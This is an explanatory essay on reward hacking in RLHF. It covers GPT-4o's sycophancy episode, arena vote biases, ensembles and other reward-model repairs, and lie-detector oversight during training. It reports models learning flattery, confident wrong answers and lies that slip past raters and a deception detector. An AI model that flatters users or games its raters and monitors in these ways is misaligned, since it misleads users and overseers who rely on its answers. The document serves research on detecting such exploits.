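OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the shift towards sycophancy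 larger.

Before the release, OpenAI put the model through several checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some found that its behaviour felt slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI had to weigh a few testers' impressions against the favourable numbers. It released the model because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. After two days of watching how people used the model, OpenAI changed its system prompt on Sunday night and began a full rollback to the earlier version on Monday.

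This is the clearest case of a model learning a habit in training from a feedback signal and users then approving of it. OpenAI must have predicted users' reactions somehow during training, but it doesn't say how. Users' approval also rose in Meta's similar experiment with heart reactions.

OpenAI's account is limited as evidence because the company gives no figures for the user trial or for the effect of each change, and it presents its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, so the thumbs data may have been one of several causes. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

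*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". That suggests one way to reconcile the trial with the withdrawal. A user can enjoy one flattering reply and still not want an assistant that praises every plan, so the users in the trial may have correctly judged the replies they saw.

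OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

### Winning votes and fooling voters

A user who votes for a friendly answer because they prefer friendliness has not been fooled, though a developer who wants blunt answers may still consider the friendliness an exploit. To show that voters were fooled, researchers have to find votes that the voters would take back if they knew more about the answers.

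Some influences on votes can't reflect anything voters value. The clearest example is a bias towards the answer on the left, which Arena found in conversations where the site had turned an ordinary chat into a battle. Training can't exploit this bias, because the model doesn't choose which side its answer appears on.

Scale AI found that its users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, even after adjusting for length and formatting. It suggests that users take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, though some unmeasured difference between the answers could also explain the result. If Scale AI is right, users could mistakenly vote for a model that pauses for no reason.

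Holding the content fixed answers only part of the question. When two answers say the same things, visitors may prefer the one with headings because it is easier to use.

Studies that check answers for errors give more direct evidence of whether style misleads people. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers and experts compare answers with deliberate flaws. The judges were more lenient towards factual errors than towards answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Hosking and colleagues likewise found that crowdworkers noticed fewer errors in answers with a confident tone. However, these raters were not voting on the arena, and a rater who sees an error may still prefer the longer answer for other reasons.

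The two explanations are easiest to distinguish if people vote twice, once before they see the correct solution and once after. An arena could try this on math or programming questions where exactly one of the two answers is right. The figures below are invented and show the share of votes for the wrong answer.

| Battle | Before seeing the solution | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers in the same style | 20% | 6% |
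| Wrong answer in the more popular style | 32% | 8% |

Here the popular style wins the wrong answer 12 more votes per hundred before people know the solution, but only 2 more afterward. The style won the other 10 by hiding the mistake. If the lower row of the second column had shown 18%, most of the extra voters would have preferred the style even with the mistake, so it would not have fooled them.

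Liang and colleagues' experiment with shoppers came close to this design, because participants rated the chatbot before and after they learned how their purchase had turned out. No published arena ranking separates votes in this way, but Arena has started to collect other evidence. Since June 2026 it has ranked models on longer tasks using signs such as whether users download the resulting files or have to correct the model. In October it added an index of failures that includes false attribution and false claims to have completed work. Researchers looking for voters who were fooled could start with models that win many votes but do badly on this index.

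Even the same voters can change what they reward. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber* argues that visitors' standards have risen. Many models on the site are fixed versions, so a change in how people vote on them can come from the voters rather than the models. As people see more AI writing, they may learn to distrust a style that once impressed them, or grow bored with it.

Flattery has no answer key, so to test whether it fooled users, a researcher could show them the reply they liked next to the reply the same model gives to someone with the opposite opinion. Users who withdraw their approval after seeing the model praise both sides had mistaken the praise for an honest judgment, while those who still like the reply got the encouragement they wanted.

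## Does repairing the reward model leave the exploits that people share?

Most repairs of a reward model aim to make it predict its raters better. That should remove errors that only the reward model makes, but not the raters' own mistakes, so a larger share of the remaining exploits should also fool people.

Exploits that also fool people can make up a larger share of those left after a repair without growing in number. In the earlier example, true quality has a variance of 1, the raters' error 0.25 and the reward model's error 0.5. Suppose a repair cuts the last figure to 0.1. The table gives the average error in the answers that best-of-100 selects. In the correlated case, the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, so the reward model tends to exaggerate whatever raters overrate.

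| Case | Raters' error | Reward model's error | Raters' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, before repair | 0.47 | 0.95 | 33% |
| Independent errors, after repair | 0.54 | 0.22 | 71% |
| Correlated errors, before repair | 0.74 | 1.17 | 39% |
| Correlated errors, after repair | 0.67 | 0.37 | 65% |

The repair roughly halves the total error in both cases, but the raters' share of it rises steeply. The raters' error itself grows slightly in the first case and shrinks in the second, where the repaired reward model exaggerates it less. A developer who trusts the repaired model may also optimise harder. With independent errors, going from best-of-100 to best-of-10,000 after the repair would raise the raters' error from 0.54 to 0.83, but it would also raise quality from 2.16 to 3.31.

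The argument assumes that the repair uses no information about quality beyond the raters' labels, and that it brings the reward model closer to raters across the outputs the policy can find, rather than just moving its errors elsewhere. Research on images offers some support, since attacks on robust classifiers swayed people far more than attacks on ordinary ones. The results of repairing reward models have been more mixed.

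### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, usually by averaging them, in the hope that their errors cancel. To test this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size that differed only in their random seeds. They pretrained five copies of a language model on general text and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same labels.

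The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but they disagreed much more about outputs that one of them had selected. Two models with different pretraining picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. Much of their error was therefore specific to each model, so averaging could reduce it. On Reddit summaries, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above one from the starting model 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% when an average of five models with shared pretraining did, and 90% when the five had different pretraining.

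But averaging the reward models' scores did not remove five habits. A policy trained to be a helpful assistant came to use lists in roughly 50% of its answers, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. When the reward was for factual consistency with a news article, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every model in the ensemble rewarded these habits, so the average did too.

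Raters may not have shared all five errors. Lists were about equally common in the answers raters preferred and the ones they rejected, so there is no sign in the labels that these raters liked them. Raters slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and the policy then greatly exaggerated both. The ensemble therefore kept some exaggerated preferences and probably some artifacts. Automatic judges did all the scoring, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the remaining habits would have fooled people.

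Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the mathematics. Suppose each of J judges has an error made up of a common part c and an individual part u, all independent of one another. Then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

If the models' common error has a variance of 0.3 and their individual error 0.2, averaging five models reduces the total variance from 0.5 to 0.34, and no number of models can bring it below 0.3. The common error includes the raters' mistakes, which every model learned from the labels, and any quirks that the models share with one another but not with people. An ensemble therefore raises the proportion of exploits that fool people by less than a repair that removed every artifact would.

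Afrin and Shihab also tested ensembles against verified answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems, and they kept the answer with the highest average score from five judges. The kept answer was correct for 10.0% of the problems, although at least one of the 32 was correct for 36.7%. Averaging five judges was better than using one, by 2.8 percentage points on average. They also tried other ways of combining the scores, such as taking the lowest or giving less weight to judges with similar errors, but none did clearly better than the plain average.

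Later work has mostly made ensembles more varied or reduced the compute they need, neither of which corrects mistakes in the labels. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that put several scoring layers on one shared model, average the weights of separately trained models, or send each prompt to specialised sub-models.

### Removing one bias at a time

A developer who already knows about a bias can try to remove it directly. *One Bias After Another* tried this on five reward models by editing their internal activations, the lists of numbers a model computes from a text before scoring it. The researchers found a direction for length by taking the difference between the average activations for long and short correct answers to the same maths problems. They then subtracted the part of each answer's activations that lay along that direction before the reward model scored it.

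The table shows how often each reward model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. The short correct answers averaged 171 words and the long ones 477.

| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Long correct answer, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
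| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older model could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones of similar length, and gave longer answers higher scores. The four newer models have the opposite bias and often score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers seem to have overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove the preference for length. Removing the direction closed most of the gap in three of the four newer models, but the small improvement in the last row could be due to chance.

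The repair also nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy caused by expressions of uncertainty. Before it, beginning a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. In some of the models, the repair also reduced a bias towards answers in certain positions in a list of options.

Sycophancy was harder to remove. The researchers could not reduce the reward models' agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing their agreement with right ones or causing other damage. They also argue that a bias towards the writing style of particular language models is too entangled with content for a simple correction. The correlation between the reward and how typical a text was of a given model averaged only about 0.1, but it was 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

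The bias against uncertainty was easy to remove, even though people probably share it. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the most authoritative answers. So sycophancy probably didn't survive just because people share it. The difference seems to be in how the reward models represent the two features. The repair could also go beyond the raters' labels, because the researchers already knew which answers were correct and had decided that a correct answer should still score higher than an incorrect one when it hedges. A developer who can name a shared exploit may therefore be able to remove it.

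Repairing the reward models had a small effect on true quality. When the researchers used the repaired models to choose among 64 answers to each maths problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

### When the policy finds another exploit

Removing one bias may only lead the policy to exploit another. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows this with a length penalty. The researchers trained a small Llama model against a Skywork reward model, subtracted points for every token, and ran each setting four times.

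| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at the original model's levels, so RLHF alone did not cause the shift. Shorter answers have less room for caveats, so part of the rise in confidence may come directly from the penalty rather than from the reward model scoring confident answers higher.

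In this case, a repair aimed at an amplified preference may have increased the number of exploits that fool people, as well as their share. Confident wrong answers are among the outputs raters most often miss. The researchers did not show these answers to raters, so nobody knows how many would have approved of them.

The paper proves that testing a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers cannot always show whether the repair removed the bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. The proof pairs one repaired reward model with four starting policies. The test results are identical, but after training, one policy improves without a new bias, one improves but picks up a new bias, and two get worse in different ways.

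The researchers found a practical example in an earlier method for correcting length bias. Across answers to many prompts, the method cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the method left all four of the newest reward models favouring shorter answers to general instructions. In three of them, the new bias was stronger than the original one. With one reward model, the accuracy of the selected maths answers fell by 3.6 points.

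They also surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with enough reported results to rule out a shift to another bias. They recommend optimising a policy against the repaired model and measuring at least the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the policy's outputs.

### Using the reward model to find its own mistakes

The methods above need someone to name the bias. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to search for answers that it scores wrongly. Their method, REFORM, works in four steps:

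1. Take a policy that follows the raters' preferences and have it write an answer one token at a time. At each step, consider its five most likely tokens and pick one that lowers the reward while keeping the text fluent. This should give a good answer with a low score.
2. Do the reverse with a policy trained on flipped preferences, to get a bad answer with a high score.
3. Keep an altered answer only if it reverses the reward model's ranking of the original pair.
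4. Add the corrected pairs to the training data and train a new reward model from scratch.

They applied this to the 5% of pairs on which the reward model had the lowest loss, because earlier work suggested that such pairs influence training most. This raised the number of pairs in one dataset from 42,537 to 46,790. On average, the new reward models were more robust when the researchers padded the preferred answers, repeated phrases or misspelled words. Their accuracy on unaltered pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other.

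All of REFORM's information about quality comes from the original labels, so it fits the argument about repairs closely. If raters wrongly preferred answers with invented sources, a policy trained on their choices will write such answers, and REFORM will treat them as good answers that should score higher. Its choice of pairs with a low loss makes this more likely. A low loss means that the reward model scores the rater's choice well above the other answer, so a mistake shared by the rater and the model looks like an ideal training example. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini and GPT-4, but not people, to check whether altered answers still belonged to the intended class, which could catch some of these cases. They suggest collecting new human labels for the altered answers, which would help if the new raters knew more than the original ones.

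Earlier repairs have similar limits. Adv-RM tends to miss errors that two reward models share, and Bharadwaj and colleagues' retraining did not help with structure or sycophancy.

### Giving the labeller information that raters lacked

Better labels reduce the other part of the error, which comes from the raters. In the example with independent errors, suppose a developer leaves the reward model's error variance at 0.5 and cuts the raters' from 0.25 to 0.05. Best-of-100 then selects answers with an average of 0.10 points of raters' error, down from 0.47. The average error from the reward model itself rises from 0.95 to 1.01 in the selected answers, so the developer will see more artifacts relative to shared exploits.

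The most direct way to improve labels is to check the answers. Wen and colleagues' control runs rewarded only correct answers, and approval of wrong answers rose much less. This works only where someone can check the answers, and the policy can still exploit gaps in the check.

Labellers can also rate outputs in hindsight, when they know more. Liang and colleagues trained a shopping assistant on such ratings, and people regretted its advice much less often. This is the best evidence from people that extra information in the feedback can remove a shared exploit, although the experiment had no separate reward model.

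Chandna and colleagues made a different kind of repair in the reading experiment by giving the reward model the missing passage, which raters already had. Raters with three minutes to read could still have made the same mistakes as before. To test whether more time helps, a developer could train one reward model on three-minute verdicts and another on unhurried ones, train a policy against each, and compare how often the two policies' wrong answers fool people.

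Written criteria can direct a labeller's attention to a known problem, but they cannot supply facts the labeller lacks. Their effect also depends on who applies them. Anthropic's written principles favoured sycophancy when one language model did the judging and discouraged it when another did.

Careful labelling is expensive, so developers may want to reserve it for suspicious answers. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) studied a way of doing this called SOLiD. A simple classifier, trained on answers known to be truthful or deceptive, uses the language model's internal activations to flag likely lies. An expensive labeller judges the flagged answers and a cheap one judges the rest.

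The researchers simulated both labellers. The cheap one preferred an unflagged lie to the truth 73% of the time, while a flagged lie beat the truth only 12% of the time. They then trained reward models and policies on the resulting labels. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of answers from a 1-billion-parameter policy and 14% of answers from a 405-billion-parameter one. Rejecting flagged answers, without an expensive labeller, worked about as well at this setting.

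Even 14% is far too high for a detector that catches 99% of lies. If it had missed only 1% of them, undetected lies would have made up at most 1% of answers, even if the policy had lied in every one. The detector must have missed a much larger share of the trained policy's lies, as one would expect if training favoured the lies it tended to miss. A detector trained on a different kind of conversation also raised too many false alarms to be practical. And a detector of lies may not recognise honest mistakes. In Wen and colleagues' study, a similar classifier did little better than guessing on the trained policy's wrong programs.

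### What a developer can detect

People can find artifacts fairly easily by reading the policy's answers. If 5% of the answers contain an artifact that any reader would reject, people who read 60 answers chosen at random have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The answers must come from the optimised policy, since the starting model may almost never produce the artifact.

More checking by the same kind of rater does little to reveal a shared exploit. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, raters approved 65% to 70% of the trained model's wrong answers, so a spot check by those raters would have caught only about a third of them. An expert who can reliably check the answers can learn much more from a small sample. If 10% of approved answers are wrong, the expert has a 96% chance of finding at least one error among 30 of them.

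Comparing reward models with one another is cheaper, but it reveals only the errors they do not share. If every reward model in an ensemble overrates confident answers by two points, the models' scores are the same as they would be if those answers really were two points better. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that, without further assumptions, no analysis of the judges' scores alone can identify an error common to all of them.

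Agreement is weak evidence even among judges with different developers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

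9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

When all nine judges agreed, they still differed from the human majority 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of the questions were ambiguous, so not every difference was a clear mistake. But on a set of answer pairs with known correct choices, the nine judges were again worth only about two independent ones. These judges were prompted models that had not been trained on a shared set of preference labels. Reward models trained on the same labels have another reason to agree, because they also learn the same raters' mistakes.

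| Source of the error | Do reward models trained on the same labels disagree? | Do ordinary raters object? | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quirk of one reward model | Usually | Usually | A second reward model or a spot check |
| A quirk that the reward models share | Rarely | Usually | A spot check by people |
| A mistake that raters make too | Rarely | Rarely | Verified answers or better-informed judges |

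The outside check has its own errors. If a developer measures five judges against one imperfect standard, any error in the standard looks like an error that all five judges share. Afrin and Shihab show that two standards can solve this problem if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. Such standards are hard to find for the tasks that most need RLHF. When Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible standards, the correlation was 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.
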